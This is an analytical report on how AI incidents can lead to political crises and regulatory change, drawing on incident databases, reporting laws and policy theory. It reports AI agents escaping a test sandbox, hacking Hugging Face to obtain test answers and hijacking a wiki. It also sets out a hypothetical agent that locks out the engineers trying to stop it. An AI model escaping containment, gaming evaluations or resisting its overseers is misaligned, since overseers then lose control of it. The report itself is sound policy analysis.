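# How a major AI accident might spread into political crisis and regulatory upheaval

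## What counts as an AI accident, a political crisis and regulatory upheaval

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident transformed the American nuclear industry. In April 2013 a fertiliser plant exploded in West, Texas, killing 15 people, but the federal rules for storing ammonium nitrate, the chemical that blew up, changed little.

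Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are machines that work out from their inputs how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, and hospitals, carmakers, banks and ministries now rely on them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the phrase "an AI Three Mile Island" for an accident that would damage the reputation of the whole industry. Whether such an accident would also unseat a minister or lead to a new law is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as an accident, a crisis and a change in the rules.

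### Accidents, misuse and near misses

An AI accident is serious harm that an AI system causes and no person intended. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) may break into a company's servers in pursuit of some goal, but the break-in is still unintended if no human asked for it. If someone did ask for it, it is misuse. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice to steal a pensioner's savings is also misusing AI, even if the tool works exactly as its makers planned. Accidents and misuse probably have different political effects, because misuse has a culprit outside the company that built the system, while after an accident people will blame the developer, the operator or the officials who let them carry on.

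A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses can still matter politically by serving as warning shots, which are incidents short of catastrophe that make larger dangers credible to people who had doubted them. "AI incident" is the umbrella term for accidents, misuse, near misses and harm too slight to count as an accident.

Real events can be hard to sort into these categories. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports and documents about AI harms, has a classification page covering 100 incidents. Coders found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and could not tell for the other 44. Intent was easier to judge, and they classified 72 incidents as accidents, meaning they were unintended.

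No consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that public collections of incidents largely follow either the AI Incident Database's own definition or one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies.

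The AI Incident Database includes any event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. To test causation, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, have editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They also limit near harm to cases where something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own odd movements and shuts down, because a safeguard worked.

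The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". Deliberate misuse counts the same as any other use. The paper also defines two more severe categories: serious incidents, such as those that cause a death, and AI disasters, which disrupt a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

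Atherton and McGregor's guide includes a case whose classification may depend on which of the two definitions is used. The victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer the money when a bank employee steps in. The database classifies this as near harm, and therefore as an incident. Under the OECD's definition it looks like a hazard, because the money never moved, unless the victim's distress was severe enough to count as harm to health.

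The difference matters little for an archive, because a researcher who wants the near misses can add the hazards back in. It matters far more when a legislature writes a definition into a statute, because the wording then determines who must report what to the government.

### The Hugging Face breach under four definitions

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could hack in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how agents running on the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

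Both public collections treat the breach as an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties. An entry in the OECD's automated monitor, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), labels the breach an incident together with a separate episode in which OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. The breach was plainly unintended, so whether it was an accident depends on whether the harm was serious. The case for serious harm is weaker, because an earlier OECD entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), records that the agents stole no customer data.

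California's statute sets a much higher bar. Under SB 53, which became law in 2025, developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four situations that qualify. Three of them require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
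- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars of damage.

An analysis by the California Assembly adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage, so an AI accident whose only effect was a stock market crash might not qualify. The remaining situation requires no injury, but the model must deceive its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation meant to bring it out, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

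Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against those conditions and found room for doubt on each. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means. The evaluation was meant to elicit hacking, though hardly of a real company. Greater catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to show, because little money was lost and nobody was hurt. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, an official of the emergency office, told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition.

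Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer without the information a report would provide. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reading of the law, but it means the state will learn about doubtful cases only if companies choose to report them.

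The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, but it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Because of that exemption, cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from a European think tank, found no clear duty to report the breach. OpenAI did file an EU report on the German wiki, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026) reports that nobody has spelled out which obligation it was meeting.

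The same event was therefore recorded as an incident in two archives but fell outside the reporting law of the state where OpenAI is based. As a result, the public account came from the companies and from investigators whom OpenAI let in on agreed terms. Mission Local reports that these investigators could examine 18 days of activity and agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

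The reporting definition did not settle the matter, though. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. Duball reported on 2 October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company. The threshold may also change. In November, the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

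### Two outcomes and their grades

In a political crisis, a minister, a government or a whole regime is at risk of losing power. Regulatory upheaval is a large, fast change in the laws, agencies or enforcement that govern an industry. Either can happen without the other. Anger at a prime minister over an accident may lead to a lost confidence vote but no change to the safety code, and a parliament may rewrite the code without any minister losing office.

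Political crises have three grades of severity. In the mildest, a minister or the head of an agency leaves office. In the next, a government falls through resignation, a lost vote or an election that the accident brought forward. In the most severe, people doubt the political system itself, not just who should govern. In most of the hard cases, it is unclear whether the accident caused the crisis. A minister who leaves in a reshuffle eight months after a train crash may or may not have left because of it, and a coalition partner that already wanted to leave the government will readily cite the deaths as its reason.

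Regulatory change ranges from new guidance or tougher enforcement under existing law, through a new statute, to a new agency or an outright ban. The lowest grade barely counts as upheaval, and Bonta's investigation puts the Hugging Face breach at least at that grade. The grades measure how much regulation changes, not whether people are safer, so a ban on a harmless product would rank at the top even though a technical standard that saves lives might not rank.

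The cause of regulatory upheaval is just as hard to establish. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, after eight members of Congress had written to him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". A year later he signed a weaker bill, SB 53. No AI disaster happened in between, so California reached the middle grade, a new statute, without one. If the Hugging Face breach had happened in the summer of 2025, many people would have said it caused the law.

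### Selection on the outcome

Famous accidents are mostly famous because of what followed them, so they are a misleading sample. Studying only accidents that had large consequences is an error that social scientists call selection on the outcome. The table illustrates this error with invented numbers for 200 accidents. A "large consequence" is a fallen government or a major change in the rules.

| | Large consequence | Little or no consequence | All accidents |
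|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody had ignored a warning | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Nobody had ignored a warning | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| All accidents | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Of the 200 accidents in the table, large consequences followed 5% of those with an ignored warning and 5% of those without. A historian who studies only the ten accidents with large consequences will find an ignored warning behind nine of them, and may well wrongly conclude that ignored warnings turn accidents into upheavals. The historian will also think that accidents tend to change things, when 190 of the 200 changed little or nothing.

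Statistical studies often express such comparisons as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in cases with some condition divided by the odds in cases without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the table, the odds of a large consequence are 9 to 171 with an ignored warning and 1 to 19 without one. These odds are equal, so the ratio is 1.

Adding the quiet accidents to the sample only partly solves the problem, because people investigate them less thoroughly. Suppose the ten consequential accidents each get a full inquiry, while researchers find only 57 of the 171 ignored warnings behind the quiet ones. The sample then has 57 quiet accidents with a recorded warning and 133 without, and the odds ratio rises from 1 to 21, although the accidents themselves have not changed.

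Something similar may already be happening with AI. The AI Incident Database's record of the Hugging Face breach includes a dozen reports, one of them a *New York Times* story about two OpenAI employees whose security warnings executives ignored. Publicity about the breach gave reporters good reason to look for such warnings, which few would do for an incident nobody had heard of.

The incident collections also reflect what the press chooses to cover. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the results into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An event that no outlet covered cannot enter the data. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such collections over-represent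 sudden, dramatic events in the English-language press and miss slow or diffuse harm. They add that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm, so a rising count could reflect a change in any of the three. Press coverage is presumably part of how an accident becomes political, so the events most likely to enter the data are also the ones most likely to have had political consequences.

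No single kind of evidence avoids all these problems. Case histories come mostly from the table's first column of figures. They can show the steps from an accident to a resignation or a statute, but not how often an accident gets that far. Statistics over many events can give that frequency, though mostly for disasters that didn't involve AI. Records of AI incidents cover the right technology but include few events with consequences at the upper grades. Forecasts address the question directly, but there are hardly any outcomes yet to check them against. A pattern that appears in the case histories and still holds when the quiet accidents are counted is much more trustworthy than one based on either kind of evidence alone. Where the two disagree, the first thing to check is whether the quiet accidents were left out.

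## Theories of how an accident becomes a political event

Five steps lead from an accident to a resignation or a new law: attention, attribution, blame, mobilisation and decision. People have to hear about the accident, and somebody has to work out what caused it, or at least persuade others that they have. The public then has to hold some person or organisation responsible. Groups with something to gain or lose have to organise, and finally somebody in power has to decide to resign, sack a colleague or change the law.

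Most accidents never lead to a decision, partly because there are five steps between the event and the decision. Even if an accident is fairly likely to get past each step, it can be unlikely to get past all five. With a 60% chance at each step, for example, only about 8% of accidents would reach the end (0.6⁵). The 60% is invented, and the real steps aren't independent, since reporters and opposition politicians dig hardest into the accidents that everyone is already talking about. That probably makes the true figure higher.

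The political response to an accident depends on whom people blame. Blame is easy to confuse with attribution, which identifies the cause, but blame also requires the belief that someone should have acted differently. An inquiry may establish that a faulty sensor brought down an aircraft and still conclude that nobody could have known about the fault. People who blame a company, or a law that let the company cut corners, will push for new rules. Those who blame a minister, as the same people may well do, will push for the minister to go.

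No single theory covers the whole chain. Each of the main ones explains one or two steps well and says little about the others.

### Why some accidents get attention

The American political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a "potential focusing event" in 1997 and repeats the definition in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). Such an event is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. The community can be a place or a group with a common interest. The timing matters because officials and companies can't prepare their version of events before the public learns what happened.

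Accidents also get more attention when the harm is concentrated in one event. A plane crash gets far more attention than the same number of deaths spread over many car crashes. Accidents that happen close together also increase the attention paid to each other. When the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed American transport specialists in the late 1970s, they mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the following year. By the same reasoning, an AI hiring tool that wrongly rejects a few applicants every day for years would not be a focusing event, even if it did more total harm than a spectacular one-day failure.

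Birkland's definition doesn't explain why some small accidents provoke a stronger public reaction than large ones. *Perception of risk*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987), offers an explanation. It reported that people's judgements of hazards vary along two main dimensions, dread and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they can't control it, if it could kill many people at once, or if those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its harm. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' ratings of risk, by contrast, followed expected deaths fairly closely.

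An accident's signal value is how strongly people take it as a warning of future dangers. It depends on how much dread the technology inspires and how unknown its risks seem. A train wreck can kill dozens without changing how people view trains. A minor accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause an uproar, as Three Mile Island did, if people take it as a sign of worse to come. AI systems are new and their workings are hard to observe, so they presumably score high on unknown risk. The dread they inspire must depend on what they do, and a system that runs a power grid is likely to inspire more than one that recommends films.

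Slovic also helped extend this work from individuals to whole societies. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, compare the flow of information about a hazard to a signal passing through a stereo receiver. Scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners and groups of friends act as "amplification stations". Each picks up only part of the information, interprets it with rules of thumb, attaches values to it, checks the interpretation against what peers think, and then decides whether to tolerate the risk or act on it. Each also passes a changed message to the next station.

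The process can start while an agency is still assessing a risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were worried about contaminated food and water, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical through the air. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not those from the air.

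Stations can also weaken the signal. Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of well-documented dangers that worried the public relatively little. When stations amplify the signal, the effects spread well beyond the original harm, to sales, house prices, insurance costs, protests, regulation and even other technologies. These indirect effects often depend less on how many people died than on whether institutions seemed adequate, whether someone could be blamed, and whether officials seemed to handle the risk fairly.

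The framework's weakness is that "amplified" may mean only that people reacted more strongly than the experts expected, which an observer can judge only after seeing the reaction. Kasperson and colleagues themselves called the framework "fledgling" and left open whether a theory built on it could predict public responses.

### The fight over severity and cause

After attention comes an argument about what happened. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, in *Crisis exploitation* (2009), treat this argument as a contest in which governments and their critics all try to escape blame, gain political support and protect or promote the policies they favour. The contestants argue partly over how serious the event was, and each answer suits somebody:

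- If it was an unfortunate incident with no wider meaning, nobody needs to resign and no rule needs to change. This suits whoever is content with things as they are.
- If it was a grave threat to a system worth defending, people should rally round. This suits a government that did nothing obviously wrong, and agencies that want more money or powers.
- If it exposed something that had been rotten for years, it is an opportunity to clear the rot out. This suits the opposition and campaigners for reform.

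Ministers and their critics also argue over the cause. A minister who can trace the accident to something outside the government's control, such as a foreign hacker or bad luck, has a good chance of escaping blame. Critics will look for a cause inside the government, such as a budget cut or an unread memo. The fight over who stays in office is separate from the fight over policy, so a politician can make concessions in one to help win the other. For example, a minister in trouble may promise a reform they had not supported before in order to keep the job.

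A crisis can put more at stake than one person's job. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell noted in *Conclusions* (2008) that it may discredit the ideas that led people to accept those in authority. An argument over an accident might therefore grow into doubt about a whole political system, although such doubt usually depends on many earlier grievances.

Sometimes no single explanation of an accident prevails. Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, compared the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic to draw lessons for AI. It concluded that disputes over the origin of COVID-19, politicised expertise and scattered blame prevented the shared sense of threat that international cooperation required. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) likewise describes the pandemic as a focusing event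 that came with a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation. Three crises are too few to establish a general rule, but the problem could be worse for AI because the evidence about why a system failed is often on the servers of the company that built it.

### What people hold against a government

A government can take the blame for an accident it did not cause if it responds badly. It can also come out stronger. Olson and Gawronski (2010), in *From Disaster Event to Political Crisis*, argue that a disaster abruptly returns people to worrying about food, water and shelter, just when the media and the public are watching officials most closely. People then judge the authorities on six things:

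| | What people ask |
|---|---|
| Capability | Did the government have the resources, or could it get them? |
| Competence | Did it use them well? |
| Compassion | Did leaders show concern for the victims? |
| Correctness | Was help honest, fair and transparent? |
| Credibility | Was official information consistent and reliable? |
| Anticipation | Had the government tried to prevent the disaster and prepare for it? |

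Once a disaster has struck, leaders can do little about capability and competence, but they can still do a lot about compassion, correctness and credibility. In August 2002 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, seemed sure to lose an election when the worst floods in centuries hit eastern Germany. He and his ministers went to the flooded towns, and the government quickly announced a rebuilding plan and postponed tax cuts to pay for it. His opponent stayed on holiday on a North Sea island. Schröder narrowly kept his job, helped also by his opposition to the coming invasion of Iraq. Crises both helped and hurt President George W. Bush. His approval soared after the attacks of September 2001, but the best-known picture of him after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 showed him looking down at the damage from his aeroplane.

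These examples are persuasive but a little too easy to produce, because with six criteria and no fixed weights, a historian can find a failing behind the fall of almost any government. Olson and Gawronski attribute the political damage the Mexican government suffered after the 1985 earthquake to failure on all six criteria. For the Nicaraguan regime after the 1972 earthquake in Managua, they single out one failure, the theft of relief supplies and rebuilding money.

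Surveys offer a better test. After two earthquakes in El Salvador in 2001, pollsters asked 1,222 people why the losses had been so large. 46% said the losses were unforeseeable, 24% blamed both unforeseeability and a lack of preparation, and only 26% blamed a lack of preparation alone. That last share rose from 15% among people with no schooling to 35% among those with the most education. Respondents also rated the army's response above the government's, perhaps because they did not expect the army to prevent the losses.

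Paggione, Gawronski and colleagues (2012), in *Public Response to Disaster Response*, then tested the framework statistically using those data and a 2007 survey from Peru. The five Cs were related to how people judged the government's response and, in some settings, the president's, but anticipation was not. This casts doubt on the assumption that ignored warnings are what ruins a politician. Both disasters were earthquakes, though, and people may be less forgiving of an accident involving a machine that their own government chose to switch on.

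### From anger to a new rule

Blame alone doesn't lead to new laws. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, with some trying to widen the debate and others to contain it. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified before Congress more often and mentioned the spill by name, while oil companies testified less and preferred to discuss oil spills in general. Opponents of a reform can also stall, because its costs become more noticeable as the alarm fades.

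Kingdon's theory covers the last step. He built it from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. It borrows from the "garbage can" model of how organisations decide, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In that model, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, problems, solutions, participants and opportunities to decide exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon described three "streams" that run side by side:

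- the problem stream, in which people come to see some condition as a problem that the government should deal with;
- the policy stream, in which specialists develop and argue over proposals, often for years before anyone else takes an interest;
- the politics stream, which includes the public mood, elections and the balance of power.

A policy window opens when the three streams of problems, policies and politics can be joined, and it soon closes. "Policy entrepreneurs", who may be legislators, officials, academics or lobbyists, wait for a window and then present a proposal they already favoured as the answer to what has just happened.

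A law passed after an accident may owe more to proposals that already existed than to the accident itself. The USA Patriot Act, which expanded American police and intelligence powers within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, consisted largely of measures that the political right had wanted for years. The official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004. Birkland also describes what followed the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado. Politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, music, parents and underfunded schools, but Congress passed tougher penalties and funded school security and violence prevention, which it had the constitutional power to do.

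Existing institutions matter for the same reason. Chatham House found that crises speed up the use of existing legal mandates, emergency procedures and international forums, but rarely create new ones. Banking regulators already have the power to act on an AI accident in their sector, whereas the response to an accident in a lightly regulated field might have to wait for a legislature.

### Where the theories disagree

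Most of these theories are compatible, and a historian could use all of them to tell the story of one accident. But they make different predictions, which evidence could contradict.

| Theory | Main place in the chain | Distinctive prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing events (Birkland) | Attention, mobilisation | Sudden, concentrated harm moves an issue up the agenda more than the same harm spread over years | Slow, scattered harm gets as much attention from legislators |
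| Signal value (Slovic) | Attention | A small accident with an unfamiliar technology causes more alarm than a larger one with a familiar technology | Alarm simply rises with the number of deaths |
| Social amplification (Kasperson and colleagues) | Attention to blame | Communities that hear of the same event through different channels react differently | Reactions are the same whoever passes on the news |
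| Crisis exploitation (Boin and colleagues) | Attribution, blame | Similar accidents have different consequences, depending on who wins the argument | The physical facts predict the outcome, however well either side argues |
| Six criteria (Olson and Gawronski) | Blame of the government | A good response can leave leaders stronger than before the disaster | Leaders lose as much support after good responses as after bad ones |
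| Three streams (Kingdon) | Decision | Equally shocking accidents lead to major laws only where a workable proposal already existed | Major laws regularly follow that nobody had thought of before the accident |

If Slovic is right, an accident can have enormous consequences without killing anyone. But Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, found that in democracies high death tolls, rather than disasters as such, increase protest and shorten leaders' time in office. Both could be true if fear of another accident makes people want new rules, while anger about the last one makes them want leaders removed. A frightening accident with no deaths would then tend to lead to regulatory upheaval, and a deadly but familiar one to political crisis.

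### Can anyone see a policy window in advance?

An obvious objection to Kingdon's theory is that it fits every outcome, so it can't predict whether an accident will lead to a law. If a law passes, his followers can say that a policy window was open, and if none passes, they can say that the window stayed shut or that nobody used it in time.

Birkland concedes that his theory is "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains events only afterwards. His definition covers only *potential* focusing events, because nobody can know how strongly an event focused attention until they have watched its effects. He has usually allowed two years for this. He does think some things are predictable soon after an event, such as a rush of competing explanations and proposals, only a few of which will get far. Those predictions are very likely to come true after any big accident, so they don't test the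 theory very hard.

A better way to test Kingdon's theory is to check each stream separately before the outcome is known. The day after an accident, anyone can check whether a relevant bill already exists, whether a regulator has the power to act, and whether the bill's supporters control the committee that would consider it. They can then record a prediction about whether a major law will pass within two years. If major laws passed just as often where these conditions were missing, that would be evidence against the theory. The politics stream is the hardest to check this way because the accident itself may change the public mood. Measuring that mood a month later would help, but the measurement would include part of the accident's effect.

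Such a test also needs a baseline, because policy windows can open for reasons other than accidents, such as elections, and SB 53 passed without an accident. The test should therefore compare how often laws pass after accidents with how often similar laws pass without them.

### A week without card payments

Suppose an AI agent manages the system that approves card payments in a region of eight million people. One day it misclassifies a surge of ordinary purchases as fraud and starts declining every card. It also classifies the engineers' attempts to stop it as part of the fraud and revokes their access. Cards don't work again for a week. Nobody can show that anyone died, but people without cash run short of food and medicine, and small shops lose most of the week's takings.

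The failure is almost certain to attract attention because it is sudden, rare, harmful and concentrated in one place. Ministers learn of it at about the same time as everyone else, probably while paying in a shop. People can see that it is serious without press coverage, so calling it an unfortunate incident is unlikely to work. On Slovic's dimensions it scores high on unknown risk and moderately on dread, since few people think of a declined card as deadly. Its signal value would rise sharply if hospitals or electricity companies were found to be using the same agent.

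In the first case, a software company sold the agent to the region's banks. For several days it will probably be unclear who is to blame. The vendor says the banks set the agent up wrongly, the banks say the product was defective, and rumours spread of a foreign cyberattack. All of these suspects are outside the government, so ministers can present the failure as a threat that they are dealing with. If they get emergency cash to the towns, visit the worst-hit places and give out reliable information, they may end the week more popular than they began it, as Schröder did.

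Shopkeepers, consumer groups and banks then mobilise, most of them wanting something specific. Campaigners for the right to pay in cash can cite the accident in support of an old proposal. The financial regulator already has powers over banks and their suppliers, so within weeks it could order them to keep a manual fallback. A general AI law is less certain, because it would need a bill that was already in circulation, and opponents would argue that the accident was a payments problem that should be solved through payments rules. The most likely result is therefore a quick change in financial rules, with no political crisis unless ministers mishandle the response.

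**A government system with ignored warnings.** In this hypothetical case, the finance ministry built and ran the same agent, and officials had set aside two written warnings from their own engineers. Because the ministry holds the logs, it has the most control over how the accident is explained for the first few days. It has every reason to favour the cyberattack theory, while the opposition has every reason to look for memos. Once a warning leaks, the cause is plainly inside the government, and specific officials can be blamed.

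Under Olson and Gawronski's framework, this is a clear failure of anticipation. The surveys from El Salvador and Peru suggest that such a failure might matter less than how the ministry behaves during the week, but the two are hard to separate here. If the minister says on Tuesday that nobody could have foreseen the failure and the warning memos appear on Friday, the ministry also loses credibility, which did matter in those surveys. A minister who published the warnings on the first day might do better than one who hid them.

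Opposition parties would lead the mobilisation here, and they would want a resignation more than a technical standard. The minister might well lose office. The findings of Quiroz Flores and Smith suggest that, with no clear deaths, the government as a whole would probably survive. New rules for the AI industry would be less likely than in the vendor's case, because few people would blame the industry. The ministry might switch the system off and tighten its own rules for using AI, and an incoming minister might want to go further.

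The two versions differ both in who ran the system and in whether anyone ignored a warning, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more. In a third version, the vendor owned the system, but the financial regulator had ignored warnings about it. The public could then blame both the company and an official, and a minister who wanted to stay in office would have a strong reason to turn on the company and promise a tough new law. Of the three versions, this one seems the most likely to end with somebody losing their job and the rules changing.

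## Statistical studies of disasters, unrest and the survival of governments

Floods, storms and earthquakes happen often enough for researchers to count them, including the many that had no political consequences, which helps them avoid selecting cases by outcome. Several of the studies below rely on the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), a Belgian archive of more than 16,000 disasters since 1900. It includes any event that kills ten people, affects 100, or leads the authorities to declare an emergency or ask for help from abroad, so most entries are far smaller than the disasters people remember.

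Together, the studies cover political crises ranging from a lost election to a civil war, but they do not measure changes in regulation.

### Whether disasters cause conflict

The idea that disasters lead to unrest is old, but it long rested on case histories. Drury and Olson (1998) tested it in *Disasters and political unrest* with data from 1966 to 1980. They expected severe disasters to increase unrest, and they expected economic development, income equality and a repressive regime to reduce it. Their results supported a link between disasters and unrest. An earlier paper of theirs had reached a similar conclusion from only 12 countries.

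Studies with larger samples found similar results. Brancati (2007) studied 185 countries between 1975 and 2002 and found that earthquakes made conflict within a country more likely, especially when a strong earthquake hit a crowded area of a poor country. Earthquakes suit this kind of study because governments can't cause them. Nel and Righarts (2008), in *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict*, examined many kinds of disaster in 187 political units from 1950 to 2000. They found a significantly higher risk of violent civil conflict in both the short and the medium term. *Earthquakes, Hurricanes, and Terrorism* (2011) reported that terrorist attacks, and deaths from them, increased after deadly disasters in a sample of 167 countries.

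In 2012, however, the Norwegian political scientist Rune Slettebak added storms, floods and droughts to a standard model of civil war and found that countries that had suffered them were at lower risk. Slettebak (2013), in *Climate Change, Natural Disasters, and Post-Disaster Unrest in India*, studied Indian states from 1956 to 2002 and found that disasters increased riots where literacy was high and political violence where it was low. Both effects were statistically significant, meaning that they were unlikely to be due to chance alone, but even a trivial effect can pass that test with enough data. These effects were so weak that a disaster would make a substantial difference only in exceptional circumstances.

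Disasters could plausibly worsen political conflict or ease it. They create shortages and grievances, and they weaken the state just when people need it. But they also give a divided community an urgent task everyone agrees on. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 struck two countries that already had civil conflicts. Omelicheva (2011) recounts in *Natural Disasters* that it helped bring about a peace agreement with the rebels in the Indonesian region of Aceh, while in Sri Lanka the war flared up again.

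Several large studies support a link between disasters and unrest, so Johansmeyer (2022, *Civil Unrest and Natural Disasters*) goes too far in calling it a myth with little data behind it. The better question is how much a disaster adds to a country's existing risks.

### How much one more disaster adds

Omelicheva's study is the most helpful on this point. She started with a forecasting model built by the Political Instability Task Force, a panel of American academics funded by the Central Intelligence Agency. The model correctly classifies about 80% of onsets of serious instability using only four factors: regime type, infant mortality, official discrimination against minorities, and whether four or more neighbouring countries are in armed conflict. Omelicheva added natural disasters to see whether they improved the model.

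"Serious instability" here means an ethnic or revolutionary war with at least 1,000 deaths, a genocide, or what the Task Force calls an adverse regime change. These severe crises are rare, so Omelicheva used a method that epidemiologists use for rare diseases, which compares each patient with similar people who stayed healthy. For example, Azerbaijan had an adverse regime change in 1993. She compared its conditions in 1991 with conditions that year in three European countries, picked at random from those that stayed stable from 1991 to 1997. She did the same for onsets of instability across the world between 1955 and 2008, and ran the analysis three times with different control countries.

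In one of the three sets, each additional disaster multiplied the odds of instability two years later by 1.31. Omelicheva did not find the effect in the other two sets, or when she used a different method that allowed for differences between regions. If disasters had no effect and the three sets were independent, there would still be a 14% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test for significance (1 − 0.95³). The sets are not independent, because they share the same unstable countries, but one significant result in three is weak evidence either way. Omelicheva also tried dozens of other measures of disaster, which made a chance result more likely.

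Even if the odds ratio of 1.31 is real, the effect is small. A country with a 2% chance of becoming unstable has odds of 0.02 to 0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying those odds by 1.31 gives 0.0267, which is a probability of 2.6% (0.0267 ÷ 1.0267). The table shows the results of the same calculation for other odds ratios in the study.

| Condition | Odds ratio | A 2% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One more natural disaster of any type | 1.31, in one control set of three | 2.6% |
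| An earthquake | 2.38, in one control set of three | 4.6% |
| High infant mortality instead of low | 5.26 to 6.88 | 10% to 12% |
| Four or more neighbours in conflict | 10.67 to 19.75 | 18% to 29% |
| Partial democracy split by factions, instead of full autocracy | 48.45 to 50.12 | about 50% |

The 2% starting risk is invented. A real figure cannot be calculated from the study, because the researcher decides how many stable countries to compare with each unstable one. The risk in the last row is implausibly high, since full autocracies were the most stable regimes in the data and their true starting risk is probably far below 2%.

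Regime type explained about 31% of the variation in which countries became unstable. The Task Force's other three factors added 15 percentage points, and disasters added one or two. Whether a disaster had killed more than 1,000 people made no significant difference. In a separate analysis of African countries, where most of the instability occurred, no measure of disasters had a significant effect.

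Omelicheva concludes that disasters can set off instability only in countries that are already prone to it. Studies that found a link between disasters and instability might partly reflect this existing weakness, if they didn't measure the weakness of political institutions as closely as the Task Force did. The same is probably true of AI accidents, so if one ever brings down a whole regime, that regime will most likely have been in serious trouble beforehand.

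### Death tolls and the survival of leaders

Most political crises threaten the leader but not the regime. Quiroz Flores and Smith linked high death tolls from disasters to shorter tenures for democratic leaders. In autocracies, they found that a disaster endangers the leader almost regardless of how many people die.

They explain this by looking at whom a leader has to keep happy. A democratic leader needs the support of a large part of the population, and the cheapest way to please so many people is through services that everyone can use, such as flood defences. An autocrat depends on a small circle of generals, relatives or party bosses and can pay them directly. That circle is unharmed if thousands of poor people drown, so the autocrat mainly has to fear crowds. A disaster can bring homeless and angry people together in camps and leave the police less able to watch them. After Cyclone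 Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the army forced survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries.

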